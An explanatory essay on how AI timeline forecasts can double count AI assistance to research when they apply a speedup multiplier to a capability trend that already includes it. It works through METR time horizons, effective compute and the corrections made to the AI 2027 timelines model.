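# Double counting of AI assistance when a research speedup is added to a capability trend

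## How forecasts combine capability trends with AI research speedups

Many forecasters of advanced AI extend the record of past AI progress forward, usually at a constant rate. They then speed up the projection because AI systems will increasingly help with AI research, which should make progress faster. Each step is reasonable on its own, but researchers at AI companies already used AI tools, such as coding assistants, during some of the years the record covers. If those tools helped, the record already includes part of the speedup, and a forecaster who adds the whole speedup counts that part twice.

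Whether this happens, and how far it moves a forecast date, depends on what the forecaster extends and on how they define the speedup.

### Baseline trends

A baseline trend is the past rate of capability progress that a forecast extends into the future. To estimate it, a forecaster needs a measure that stays useful for many years. Ordinary benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks) rarely do, because models soon score close to full marks, and the scores then no longer show which model is better. The time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index stay useful for longer.

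The time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced it at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Their 170 tasks, mostly software engineering and machine-learning work, ran from single steps of about a second to projects of 30 hours. They timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks, gave the same tasks to AI models released between 2019 and 2025, and fitted a curve to each model's results:

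p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task, t is the time the task takes a human, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability and equals one half at zero. The fit finds two numbers for each model: β, which sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h, the 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the model succeeds half the time. Horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter than those at 50% but doubled at nearly the same rate. A horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long an AI runs. AI agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they can complete, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's page for new measurements.

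Horizons rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025. On a logarithmic scale, the horizons of the models released in between lie close to a straight line, with a doubling time of 207 days (95% confidence interval 166 to 240 days).

Extending the trend from o3 gives a horizon of one working month at the end of 2028. A working month is 167 hours, about 91 times o3's horizon, so reaching it takes six and a half doublings, or 3.7 years at 207 days each. Kwa and colleagues started from the fitted line, which ran below o3, and got a central estimate of mid-2029. The calculation relates capability to calendar time without modeling the causes of progress. Over the six years the trend covers, companies bought more chips, hired more people and found better methods, using whatever tools they had. The extension assumes that together these will keep raising capability at the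 same rate.

Single readings are rough. METR (2026) puts the error on a model's horizon at about a factor of two in each direction, more for recent models, and found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software. The first of these problems matters less than it seems to. A task suite that happens to be easy lifts every model's horizon together and leaves the slope almost unchanged, and the slope is what a speedup multiplies. (The slope may itself have moved: the horizon has grown faster since 2024 than the seven-month average.)

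Epoch AI, a research institute, built the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from 41 benchmarks into a single score per model. Few models have been tested on every benchmark, so the method compares models on the benchmarks they share and infers each benchmark's difficulty and each model's capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, makes no assumption about how capability grows with time or computing power, so the method does not itself smooth out changes in the pace of progress.

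Epoch AI set the ECI's arbitrary scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. But equal steps are supposed to mean equal gains, so a forecaster can extend the index as a straight line in points per year and read a steeper line as faster progress. When the index launched, 5 points roughly matched one doubling of METR's time horizon. As long as that ratio holds, a straight line on the ECI corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon.

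### Effective compute

Neither measure shows where progress comes from. AI models improve because companies train them with more computing power ("compute") and because researchers find better methods. Software progress is the improvement that comes from better methods.

Effective compute puts both on one scale. It is training compute adjusted for better methods: the compute an older method would need to match a model's performance. METR, in a survey of forecasters, gave a simple case. If a new model uses twice the compute, and its algorithms need only half as much compute for the same performance, effective compute has risen fourfold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* writes the relation as a product, the gain in compute efficiency times training compute. With A for efficiency and C for training compute, effective compute is A × C. The logarithm of a product is a sum,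 so the growth rates add:

growth rate of effective compute = growth rate of A + growth rate of C

This lets forecasters divide progress into shares. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) assumed that algorithms and compute each contributed half of AI progress in 2024. Lifland raised the software share to 55% in an update a month after publication. The division matters because AI help with research acts mainly on A. An AI system that writes and debugs code can speed up the search for better methods, but it does not give the company more chips over the same few months.

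The division is also a simplification, because the two shares may not be independent. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) treats the time horizon as some function of A × C, so faster growth in either factor brings a given horizon sooner. But it also makes the growth of A depend on the compute a company spends on experiments. If that is right, a company short of chips also makes slower software progress.

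### The progress multiplier

Kwa and colleagues listed the automation of AI research among the things that could change their trend, and thought it more likely to speed the trend up than to slow it. Forecasters who build on their work try to quantify this effect. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a quantitative model of when AI will automate coding and then research, starts from METR's trend and adjusts it down for a possible slowdown in the growth of compute, staff and data, and up for AI help with research. The forecasters also expect superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before, even if AI never helps with research. They reason that some AI system will eventually outperform people at tasks of every length, and that such a system has no finite time horizon, so the curve must at some point rise ever more steeply.

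Forecasters disagree about how much AI will help with AI research. METR asked eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in general forecasting, how likely it was that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. That would be a threefold acceleration. The specialists' median answer was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%.

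Forecasts usually express AI's help with research as a progress multiplier, m, which is how many times faster AI software progress runs with AI help than without it. An m of 1 means no speedup. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) defines its version by comparing two copies of a leading AI company. One uses AI to speed up its work on algorithms, the other may not, and neither may expand its compute by much. If the company without AI help needs five weeks to make the progress that the other makes in one, the multiplier is 5. The company without AI help may still use AI systems for some purposes, such as generating training data, and may run experiments on them, but it may not use them to choose experiments or write the code.

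The AI Futures Project has since renamed this quantity "AI software R&D uplift". The new name is easy to confuse with labour uplift, which is usually larger.

### From labour uplift to faster progress

Labour uplift is how many times as much work researchers get done with AI help. Much of the evidence from inside AI companies covers only the code they produce, which is a narrower measure. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) points out that this does not mean they did eight times as much research, since coding is only part of the job. If each line is as good and as concise as lines written before 2025, his economic models all imply that coding agents have more than doubled a researcher's total effective output. He presents this as his own opinion and notes that others at METR disagree.

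Epoch AI used language models to estimate how long an experienced engineer working without AI would have taken to make each accepted change by 41 core contributors to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In the second quarter of 2026, the estimates totaled more than 24 hours for 8% of contributor-days, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI treats its estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built different things.

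Even an accurate labour uplift overstates m, because experiments take time and compute however quickly someone writes the code for them. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect a "superhuman coder" that makes coding about 100 times faster to make research as a whole about five times faster. Writing code would take almost no time, but experiments would still have to run, and people would still have to interpret the results and decide what to try next. The rest of the speedup comes from using plentiful coding labour to save compute. The company can concentrate its chips on the most valuable project (a gain of 1.5 to 3 times), run smaller experiments (1.2 to 2), catch bugs early and stop failing runs (1.2 to 2), and test more in each experiment (1.1 to 1.5). Kokotajlo and Lifland apply a small discount for the risk that identical AI copies share the same blind spots. They lower the combined figure of 5.8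 to 5 and call the result a guess.

Another calculation by Kokotajlo and Lifland isolates the effect of a compute shortage. If every researcher works 30 times faster while the company's stock of chips stays the same, each has a thirtieth of the compute for every hour of their own work. They estimate that this cut would reduce the pace of software progress to about 22%, so the 30-fold speedup gives a multiplier of about 7 (30 × 22%). The evidence for the 22% is weak, because they extrapolated it from a poll of six AI safety researchers, after adjusting the answer for the heavier use of compute at leading companies.

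The dilution is just as strong when AI helps only modestly. Lifland and Jurkovic suggest that a 50% rise in researchers' productivity might speed up algorithmic progress by 15%. If algorithms account for half of AI progress, total progress is then 7.5% faster. A researcher could therefore truthfully report getting 50% more done each day while the capability trend barely changed.

### A worked example

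Suppose that a target lies 60 months away at the baseline pace. Half of progress comes from software and half from compute. AI help multiplies the software half by m and leaves the compute half alone, so the overall pace, as a multiple of the pace without AI help, is:

pace = (1 + m) / 2

If m stays at 1, the pace is 1 and the wait is 60 months. If m stays at 2, the pace is 1.5 and the wait is 40 months (60 / 1.5). Doubling the speed of software progress therefore cuts the wait by only a third, because compute grows no faster than before.

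| Constant m | Overall pace | Wait in months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 60 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 40 |
| 5 | 3 | 20 |
| 8.5 | 4.75 | 12.6 |

In practice, m would rise as AI systems improve. In the example, it reaches 8.5 at the target. That number was Lifland's median estimate in *Timelines Forecast* for the multiplier when a superhuman coder arrives, but the multiplier is very uncertain. His 80% range ran from 2.5 to 40, and Jurkovic's median was 5.5.

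The wait now depends on the route that m takes. Let x be the distance covered so far, counted in months of progress at the pace without AI help, so that x runs from 0 to 60. A short stretch dx takes 2/(1 + m) times dx months on the calendar, and adding up the stretches gives:

wait = ∫₀⁶⁰ 2 / (1 + m(x)) dx

The wait would be 12.6 months if m jumped to 8.5 on the first day, and 60 months if m stayed at 1 until the end. Between those limits, the forecast depends on m's starting value and how early it rises.

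The arithmetic implicitly assumes that the people who produced the observed trend had no significant help from AI. The 60 months come from that trend, but the formula measures the speedup against a pace without AI help. Published definitions use different baselines. The summary table in Kokotajlo and Lifland compares progress with AI to progress by humans only, while their fuller definition excludes only AI systems from after 2024 and leaves the earlier ones in use. The threefold acceleration in METR's survey is relative to the actual growth from 2018 to 2024, including any AI help that contributed to it. Interpreting any forecast that applies a multiplier to a trend therefore requires knowing which baseline the forecaster measures m against and whether that baseline already included AI help.

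## The objection that the trend already includes AI help

METR announced its time-horizon results in 2025 in a forum post, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. Daniel Kokotajlo, co-author of *Takeoff Forecast*, commented that the trend should be superexponential, with each doubling taking perhaps 10% less calendar time than the one before. Separately from that argument, he added that progress would slow as more compute and data became too expensive, and speed up as AI systems began to accelerate AI research substantially.

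Another commenter answered that the trend line already reflected the speedup from AI research. Engineers had for some time reported large and growing productivity gains from AI assistants, so the commenter called adding a speedup on top "double-counting". One reply was that AI help had so far added only a few percent, too little to see in the data.

A follow-up comment suggested that programmers' productivity may have been growing exponentially for about two years, and that the curve already included this growth. It cited research engineers' reports that assistants made them more than three times faster. Without the productivity growth, progress would still have been exponential but slower, though not massively so. After others in the thread doubted the threefold figure, the commenter limited it to writing code. The commenter agreed that algorithmic progress had not tripled, and an engineer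 who did report a threefold speedup now had to wait for experiments to run.

A forecaster accused of double counting may have made one or more of several mistakes: ignoring how much AI help the baseline already includes, treating an AI-assisted burst as the trend's normal slope, or using a single acceleration as evidence for two separate effects.

### A baseline that already had AI help

In the level version of the objection, a forecaster defines the multiplier m relative to research with no AI help but applies it to a trend that already includes some AI help. Let m₀ be the average multiplier over the years of the trend. The observed pace of software progress is then m₀ times the unaided pace, so the forecaster should multiply the observed pace by m/m₀ to get the future pace. Multiplying by m instead overstates the future pace by a factor of m₀.

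The error in overall progress is smaller. With the same even split between software and compute as before, and g for the observed pace:

forecast pace = g × (1 + m) / 2

corrected pace = g × (1 + m/m₀) / 2

error = (1 + m) / (1 + m/m₀)

The error starts at (1 + m₀)/2 when future help is no greater than past help. It rises towards m₀ as m grows, because software then accounts for almost all progress.

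The table applies the corrected formula to the earlier example of a target 60 months away at the trend's pace. The top row shows the result of ignoring past help.

| Past multiplier m₀ | Wait in months if m is 2 | Wait in months if m is 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 20 |
| 1.1 | 42.6 | 21.6 |
| 1.5 | 51.4 | 27.7 |
| 2 | 60 | 34.3 |

If m averaged 2 during the trend and stays at 2, the wait is still the full 60 months. A forecaster who overlooks this subtracts 20 months to account for help that researchers already had during the trend.

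Because m₀ is an average, recent help raises it less when the trend is long. METR's trend covers six years, and the commenter dated the growth in productivity to the last two. If m was 1 for four years and then averaged 1.3 for two, m₀ is 1.1. A forecaster can also avoid estimating m₀ by defining m relative to the help researchers had during the trend. The formula (1 + m)/2 is then correct, provided whoever estimates m uses the same definition.

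### A fast stretch taken as the normal pace

In the slope version, the forecaster takes a recent period of unusually fast progress as the baseline and then speeds it up for AI help. If AI help caused the fast progress, the forecast counts it twice. A longer trend would dilute this error by including the years in which AI helped least, but the forecaster has discarded those years.

The forecast depends heavily on which years are included in the fit. In METR's post, fitting only the 2024 and 2025 models made the projected date for month-long tasks about two and a half years earlier than fitting all six years. Thomas Kwa, a co-author of the paper, gave the two dates in the comments as 2027 and 2029–2030. METR saw reasons to expect recent trends to predict better than older ones. The commenter who saw AI help in the curve also favoured a shorter period, and roughly estimated that dropping the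 models from before 2022 would give a doubling time of five to six months instead of seven.

Extending the recent trend is not double counting by itself. If AI help made progress faster and goes on doing so, the recent slope is the right one to extend. The mistake lies in multiplying it again by an m that includes the same help. Let g now stand for the earlier pace, k for the recent pace as a multiple of it, and f for the share of the increase that AI help caused. Then:

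baseline used = k × g

baseline without the AI-caused increase = (1 + (1 − f)(k − 1)) × g

error = k / (1 + (1 − f)(k − 1))

If AI help caused none of the increase, f is 0 and the error factor is 1, so the baseline is not too fast. If AI help caused all of it, the baseline is too fast by a factor of k. A fall in the doubling time from 7 months to 5.5 months gives a k of 1.27. The baseline is 12% too fast if AI help caused half the increase and 27% too fast if it caused all of it. If the doubling time had fallen to 3.5 months, the figures would be 33% and 100%.

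The hard part is estimating f. A graph of time horizons can show that progress sped up, but new training methods or higher spending could have caused the same acceleration. The level version applies even to a straight trend, as long as researchers had AI help while making that progress.

### One acceleration used as evidence twice

Kokotajlo's comment gave two reasons to expect acceleration: doublings that get shorter regardless of AI help, and AI systems that speed up research. Both can be true, so including both does not by itself make a forecast wrong. The evidence version of the objection is about how a forecaster justifies them. The commenter who raised double counting allowed for one exception, which was that Kokotajlo might argue that the "kink with Claude", the recent upward bend in METR's graph, was the start of superexponential growth. But a forecaster who uses the bend as evidence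 of superexponential growth cannot use all of it again as evidence that AI help is speeding up research.

Counting the same acceleration twice can take months off a forecast. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, had a time horizon of about one hour. It would take 7.4 doublings to get from there to a working month, or about 52 months at a steady seven months each. If the first doubling takes seven months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the total is about 38 months. Now suppose that the 10% comes from acceleration observed in the trend, and that the forecaster also adds a term for AI help, sized to fit the same acceleration. Each doubling then takes 19% less time than the one before (1 − 0.9 × 0.9), and the total drops to about 29 months, nine fewer than the data support.

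Kokotajlo argued that an AI system that fails at tasks above a certain length must lack some skill that longer tasks require, and that as tasks get longer, each further increase in length requires fewer new skills. Moving from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks takes few new skills, whereas moving from six-minute tasks to one-hour tasks takes many. So if AI systems acquire skills at a constant rate, each doubling of the time horizon should take less time than the last. This argument rests on the nature of tasks rather than on the bend, so the bend can still serve as evidence for something else.

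Its weak point is the assumption of a constant rate. One commenter asked whether skills for longer tasks might take longer to learn, since examples of them are rarer and each contains more material. Kwa broadly agreed with Kokotajlo but said METR had left a superexponential forecast out of the paper because it would depend heavily on prior beliefs. No one could say whether each doubling should take 10% or 20% less time than the one before. At 20%, the 52 months become about 28. Another participant left the discussion less convinced by the argument that horizons must eventually become infinite and more interested in the one about skills.

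The less these arguments establish about the size of the superexponential term, the more a forecaster has to rely on the observed bend to set it, and the less of the bend is left as evidence that AI help has begun to matter.

### Growing help and a straight line

A forecaster could correct all of these errors and still be wrong. The corrections assume that more AI help makes the trend steeper. The follow-up comment suggested something different, namely that AI help had been growing exponentially while the trend stayed straight. That is possible if research gets harder at the same time:

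pace of software progress = m(t) × u(t)

Here u(t) is the pace researchers would manage at time t without AI, using the staff and chips they have. It falls if the easy improvements run out faster than companies add people and hardware. Suppose m rises by 10% a year and u falls by about 9%. Their product stays the same, since 1.10 × 0.91 is almost exactly 1. After four years m has risen from 1 to 1.46. A company that then gave up its AI tools would see its software progress slow by about a third, even though the trend had shown no bend.

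On this view, a survey of engineers can accurately show large gains from AI while a graph of capabilities accurately shows no acceleration. A forecaster who sees m rising and assumes that u will stay constant will predict an acceleration that doesn't happen. Dividing by m₀ corrects only the starting point, so the forecaster also needs to know how fast u is falling.

More AI help would then continue the trend at its existing rate. The trend would speed up only if AI help grew faster than research got harder. Kokotajlo's list allows for a similar outcome, since he expected scaling to slow at about the time AI began to speed up research. If the two effects cancel, AI help keeps the trend going.

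### Parallels in economics

Economists have documented cases where steady growth takes more and more research. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) compared research effort with results across industries, products and firms, and found that effort was rising substantially while productivity per researcher was falling sharply. Their best-known case is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

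Over the same decades, engineers began designing chips with software that ran on earlier chips. Each generation of hardware helped to produce the next, much as AI models now help to produce their successors. Someone who had extended Moore's law in 1980 and then added a speedup for better design software would have overestimated how good chips would become, because that software, along with the growing number of researchers, helped keep the doublings on schedule.

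The pattern holds for whole economies too. According to *Is Our Research Productivity In Decline?* (2022), which reviews the debate over these findings, research productivity in the United States halves about every 13 years. The country must therefore double its research effort over the same period to keep income per person growing at a constant rate.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) calculates how quickly research effort would have to grow to speed up technological progress. If technology advances at a constant rate when the number of researchers grows by 4% a year, then progress ten times as fast requires 40% growth a year, plus a large jump in research effort to reach that pace. Including the jump, effort would have to grow by an average of about 90% a year to fit a century of progress into a decade. Ten times as many researchers would be far too few, because the remaining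 ideas get harder to find and researchers duplicate more of one another's work.

These studies mostly count people. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones ask what happens when machines take over the work. They treat AI as the latest stage of automation that has gone on for at least 200 years, from the spinning jenny through steam and electricity to computer chips. US growth was roughly constant for most of the twentieth century, though a simple model of automation predicts that it should have risen as machines took over more tasks. The economists therefore looked for a model that fits the record.

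In their model, research consists of many tasks that are all needed, and a shortage of one cannot easily be made up with more of another. Machines perform some tasks and people perform the rest. Each year, machines take over a constant fraction of the tasks that people still do. The same number of researchers can then concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, and the number of researchers per task grows exponentially even if nobody is hired. In the long run the growth rate of ideas settles at:

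growth rate of ideas = (growth from automation + growth in the number of researchers) / d

The constant d measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Every term on the right is constant, so growth is steady. Suppose machines take over a fifth of the remaining tasks each year. They would do about half of all research tasks after three years and 89% after ten, when each remaining task would have over nine times as many researchers as at the start. The long-run growth rate would stay the same throughout, even though the change would look like a revolution to someone inside a laboratory. If automation stopped, the growth rate would fall.

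In the model, if ideas get harder to find, a single burst of automation raises the level of technology but leaves the long-run growth rate unchanged, so the trend speeds up for a while and then returns to its old slope. If ideas do not get harder to find, the same burst makes growth permanently faster. Bloom and colleagues' evidence matters to the objection because it supports the first case, in which AI help has to keep growing just to sustain the trend.

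Benjamin Jones, one of the chapter's three authors, later applied the approach to AI in particular fields of research. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, puts AI in the same category as microscopes, centrifuges and computers, which already do some research tasks far better than people. How much such machines speed up research depends on the share of tasks they can do, how well they do them, and how severely the remaining tasks limit overall progress.

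A 1% improvement in the machines raises the rate of progress by 1% times their share of research spending. With γ for the share of tasks that machines do, C for their cost advantage over people at those tasks, and θ for the strength of the bottlenecks (a negative number, further below zero for stronger ones), that share is:

machines' share of spending = 1 / (1 + ((1 − γ)/γ) × C^(θ/(θ − 1)))

If γ is one half and θ is −1, values chosen only for illustration, machines that are no cheaper than people receive half of the spending, and a 1% improvement in them speeds progress up by 0.5%. When machines are 100 times more cost-effective than people, they receive 9% of the spending, and a further 1% improvement adds only 0.09%. On the same budget, research then runs 3.3 times as fast as it would with people alone, and it can never exceed 4 times that speed, however much the machines improve. Better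 versions of existing tools thus contribute less and less. To keep speeding up research, machines have to take on new tasks, as they did throughout the period that forecasters draw their trends from.

### Where the parallels are weak

The economic cases show that steady progress can require growing inputs, but not that AI supplied those inputs in AI research. Between 2019 and 2025, AI companies greatly increased their chips and staff, and this growth alone could have offset the rising difficulty of research. In that case, the unaided pace u would have held steady, m would have stayed close to 1, and any large rise in m would be new. The steady-line argument works only if the extra staff and chips fell short and AI help filled the gap. The commenter's guess that progress would have been slower without AI help, but not massively slower, implies that the gap was modest.

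Moore's law is also a less clear example than it appears. *Below the Surface* (2026), a paper on the resilience of science, notes that chipmakers faced both physical limits and rising costs for each gain, and that the two are hard to separate. If physical limits account for much of the 18-fold increase in researchers, that increase is weak evidence of how fast better AI training methods get harder to find.

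Steady growth in the model by Aghion and colleagues depends on the assumption that machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks. They say that economists do not yet know enough to derive this pattern from something deeper. In another of their simulations, of goods production, machines also improve by 2% a year and automation proceeds just fast enough to keep capital's share of income constant. Growth then rises at an increasing rate. If machines take over every research task, the model has no steady state, and technology grows without limit in a finite time. The result for partial automation also requires that tasks substitute poorly for one another.

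Under Jones's formula, the speedup can rise sharply before that point. If machines are 100 times more cost-effective than people and the bottlenecks are the same as before, raising the machines' share of the tasks from a half to nine tenths increases the speedup from 3.3 times to about 28. Automation that spread so far within a few years would change the slope of almost any trend. Past automation took generations, so there is no historical test of such a case.

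AI help could easily grow faster than the research workforce ever has. A time horizon that doubles every seven months more than triples in a year, while the tenfold faster progress in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* requires research effort to grow by 40% a year after the initial jump. But the time horizon is a poor guide to how much work AI saves researchers. METR cautions that doubling it does not double the degree of automation. Even if people have to intervene half as often, the remaining failures will probably be more complicated and take longer to fix. Some work is worth handing to AI only if it succeeds at least 98% of the time.

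The parallels also assume that each step along the trend is harder than the one before. The evidence supports this for chips and economic growth, but Kokotajlo's argument about skills implies the opposite for time horizons. On his view, going from one-year to ten-year tasks should take less new ability than going from one-hour to ten-hour tasks. If he is right, later doublings need less research, and the trend would bend upward even with constant AI help. If Bloom and colleagues' pattern applies instead, the trend would slow with the same help. A record of how much research effort each doubling took would help decide between them, but it would have to count work done by AI as well as by people.

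## How the AI 2027 timelines model counted AI help

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027 and soon become far more capable than people. Its supporting timelines forecast, by Lifland and Jurkovic, estimated when a leading AI company would have a superhuman coder. By their definition, the company could use 5% of its compute to run 30 copies of such a system per research engineer, and each copy would finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

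The code was public, so critics could rerun the forecast with other assumptions. They found a fault in the code and argued that the model used one acceleration as evidence for two effects. The forecasters later reported that they had double counted the level of AI assistance.

### From a time horizon to a date

Lifland and Jurkovic built two models. The simpler one extends METR's time-horizon trend, and it first calculates how many doublings of the time horizon are needed to reach a superhuman coder. It starts at 15 minutes, the 80% time horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Lifland's median estimate of the horizon a superhuman coder would need was ten working years, or 20,000 hours, while Jurkovic's was a month and a half. Reaching Lifland's estimate takes 16.3 doublings.

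The model's median for the current doubling time was 4.5 months, a compromise between the seven months of METR's full record and the faster rates of recent years. At that pace, 16.3 doublings take 73 months. Lifland gave a 45% probability to a constant doubling time, 45% to superexponential growth in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and 10% to doublings that get longer. Superexponential growth cuts the 73 months to 37. The model then added about four months for making the system fast and cheap enough, and subtracted about one because companies have better models in-house than they have released.

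These months are units of progress, which Lifland and Jurkovic called "2024-months". One 2024-month is the progress that AI made in a month at the 2024 rate, whatever caused it. The unit therefore includes that year's growth in compute and whatever AI tools contributed to research that year.

The second step converts 2024-months into calendar months. At the start, m was about 1.1. This came from Jurkovic's guess that chatbots and coding assistants from 2022 to 2024 made algorithmic progress 3% to 30% faster than it would have been without them. The geometric mean of 3% and 30% is 9.5%. At the superhuman coder, m was 8.5 by Lifland's median estimate, and in between it rose along a curve as more of the distance was behind. Compute progress stayed at its 2024 rate, and the model averaged the two, which gives the formula from the earlier 60-month example:

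pace = (1 + m) / 2

The simulation moved forward one day at a time. On the first day, m was 1.1 and the simulation added 1.05 days of 2024 progress. That raised m slightly, so the second day added slightly more, and so on until the total reached the required distance. Lifland and Jurkovic ran the simulation many times, drawing values from their ranges of uncertainty. With Lifland's estimates, the median arrival date was August 2027.

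### A multiplier below 1

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal published a critique of the model that included a backcast of the multiplier. If m measures the help that researchers get from AI, it should approach 1 in the years when AI tools were of little use. In titotal's backcast it fell below 1, and the speed factor for 2022 was about 0.6. Taken literally, this means that AI tools were slowing research in 2022 and that progress in 2025 was more than 60% faster than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate of the help from AI tools was 3% to 30%. One commenter on the critique pointed out that m should never fall below 1, because researchers do not use tools that slow them down.

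According to titotal, the forecasters had assumed that setting the present multiplier to 1.1 would make the model match their view of the past. But 1.1 means "10% faster than without AI" only if the curve equals 1 when AI provides no help. A curve that grew by a constant percentage and passed through 1 in 2022 and 1.1 in 2025 would reach only about 1.17 when the superhuman coder arrived. No such curve could fit both the small past gains and the multiplier of 8.5 that Lifland expected.

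Lifland and his colleagues answered in December 2025 that the code did not do what they had intended. With s for the share of the distance covered, from 0 at the start to 1 at the superhuman coder, the two versions are:

published: m = 1.1 × (8.5 / 1.1)^s

intended: m = 1 + 0.1 × (7.5 / 0.1)^s

In the published version, m grows by a constant percentage for each unit of progress, whereas the forecasters had intended only m − 1 to grow that way. Lifland had reasoned that doubling a speedup is about equally hard whatever its size, so going from 2% to 4% takes as much progress as going from 20% to 40%. As evidence of this intent, the forecasters noted that the code stored each multiplier with 1 already subtracted, which would make little sense if they had wanted to interpolate the multiplier itself.

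Both curves start at 1.1 and end at 8.5, but they differ widely in between.

| Share of the distance covered | Published m | Intended m |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 1/4 | 1.83 | 1.29 |
| 1/2 | 3.06 | 1.87 |
| 3/4 | 5.10 | 3.55 |
| 1 | 8.50 | 8.50 |

The 60-month example shows what this does to a forecast. Lifland and his colleagues themselves used 60 months as roughly the median distance in their original time-horizon model. Adding up the calendar time along each curve gives:

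published: wait = 120 × (1 − ln(9.5/2.1) / ln(8.5/1.1)) = 31.4 months

intended: wait = 60 × (1 − ln(4.75/1.05) / ln 75) = 39.0 months

The fault therefore shortens the wait by 7.6 months, even though both versions assume the same AI help today and at the end. More than half of the difference comes from the first half of the distance, which takes 21.3 months in the published version and 25.7 in the intended one. In the full model, correcting this fault alone moved Lifland's median nine months later.

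The two curves also differ going back in time. In the 60-month example, the published formula drops below 1 within three months of progress before the start. The intended formula gives 1.008 at 36 months before the start and never reaches 1. It is also reasonably close to estimates of past multipliers that Lifland and his colleagues collected from six forecasters.

That agreement gives the intended curve only limited support, because past values of m all lie between 1 and about 1.1, and many curves stay in that range before climbing to 8.5. One commenter, for instance, proposed adding AI-driven progress to human progress and letting only the AI part grow exponentially. The backcast rules out the published curve, but it doesn't show that the intended one is right about the years that matter, when m rises from 1.1 to 8.5.

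The fault had also hidden a mismatch between the model's steady-growth curve and METR's data. The curve used a 4.5-month doubling time, while doublings in METR's record averaged seven months, so the curve falls much faster than the record when extended back to 2019. But the published multiplier also fell going back in time, which slowed the simulated past and brought the curve closer to the data. After Lifland and his colleagues corrected the fault, the curve fitted the three earliest AI models worse and those from 2024 onward better. The superexponential curve now fitted well, but they attributed this largely to luck because they had not tried a backcast before publishing.

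### The help that 2024 already contained

While checking the multiplier, Lifland and his colleagues found that they had counted some past AI help twice. The starting value of 1.1 compared present research with research that had almost no AI help, but the model applied it to 2024-months, as though AI help had raised the pace by 10% since 2024. They later estimated that m was already between 1.03 and 1.08 during 2024. Relative to that year, the starting multiplier should have been about 1.05 (1.1 / 1.05).

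This is the level version of the objection, and the earlier correction applies directly. With a 2024 multiplier of 1.05, the pace is (1 + m/1.05) / 2 and the wait rises from 39.0 to 40.2 months. The wait would be 39.8 months with a multiplier of 1.03 and 40.9 months with 1.08.

| Version of the 60-month example | Wait in months |
|---|---|
| Published interpolation | 31.4 |
| Intended interpolation | 39.0 |
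| Intended interpolation, with 2024 help divided out | 40.2 |

The double count accounts for 1.2 months, about a sixth of the effect of the faulty curve. It makes the multiplier 5% too high throughout, while the faulty curve made it 64% too high at the halfway point. This comparison holds only if AI help in 2024 was as small as the forecasters believed, and they judged its size rather than measuring it.

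The double count was easy to miss because the forecasters measured AI help against different baselines in different parts of their write-up. Their second model starts from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks on which METR has tested both people and AI systems. It then estimates how long AI will take to get from high scores on these tasks to real work at an AI company. The forecasters predicted that algorithmic progress would be 5% to 60% faster than in 2024 once AI systems matched the best people on the tasks. Because this range is already relative to 2024, neither end needs correcting for the help AI gave that year.

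### Twice the help without twice the progress

The largest correction to the time-horizon model came a month after publication, before titotal's critique. Peter Johnson, who had been examining the code, suggested or inspired a series of changes that Lifland adopted in May 2025. Lifland estimated how much each change shifted his median date. The table also includes the later correction to the interpolation.

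| Change to the time-horizon model | Effect on the median |
|---|---|
| Research gets harder as it advances | 13 months later |
| Interpolation corrected | 9 months later |
| Superexponential growth more likely at longer horizons | 5 months later |
| Uncertainty about software's share of progress | 3 months later |
| Uncertainty about how fast doublings shorten | 1 month later |
| Software's share raised from 50% to 55% | 1 month earlier |

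The effects do not add up exactly, partly because each estimate comes from a separate batch of simulations. Together, the May changes moved the median from August 2027 to February 2029. With the interpolation also corrected, the median moved to November 2029, and the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

In the earlier equation, pace = m(t) × u(t), the original model let m rise and held u constant. An m of 2 therefore made software progress twice as fast as in 2024, regardless of how much research had already been done. The May version instead assumed that each doubling of cumulative research effort produces the same amount of progress, so a single jump in yearly effort speeds up progress only temporarily, as in the economists' model of automation.

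Lifland discussed this mistake in an August 2026 interview on the AXRP podcast, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. The multiplier compares research with and without AI at the same moment, not this year's research with an earlier year's. He imagined an AI that would speed up today's research by a factor of a million, but that was working at a time when algorithms were almost as efficient as they could ever be. It would make very little progress because almost nothing would be left to find.

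He added that the old model had overestimated the effect of AI help, which was one of the main reasons its successor's dates were later. In the time-horizon model, ignoring the growing difficulty of research shifted the forecast by 13 months, while counting 2024's AI help twice shifted it by about one.

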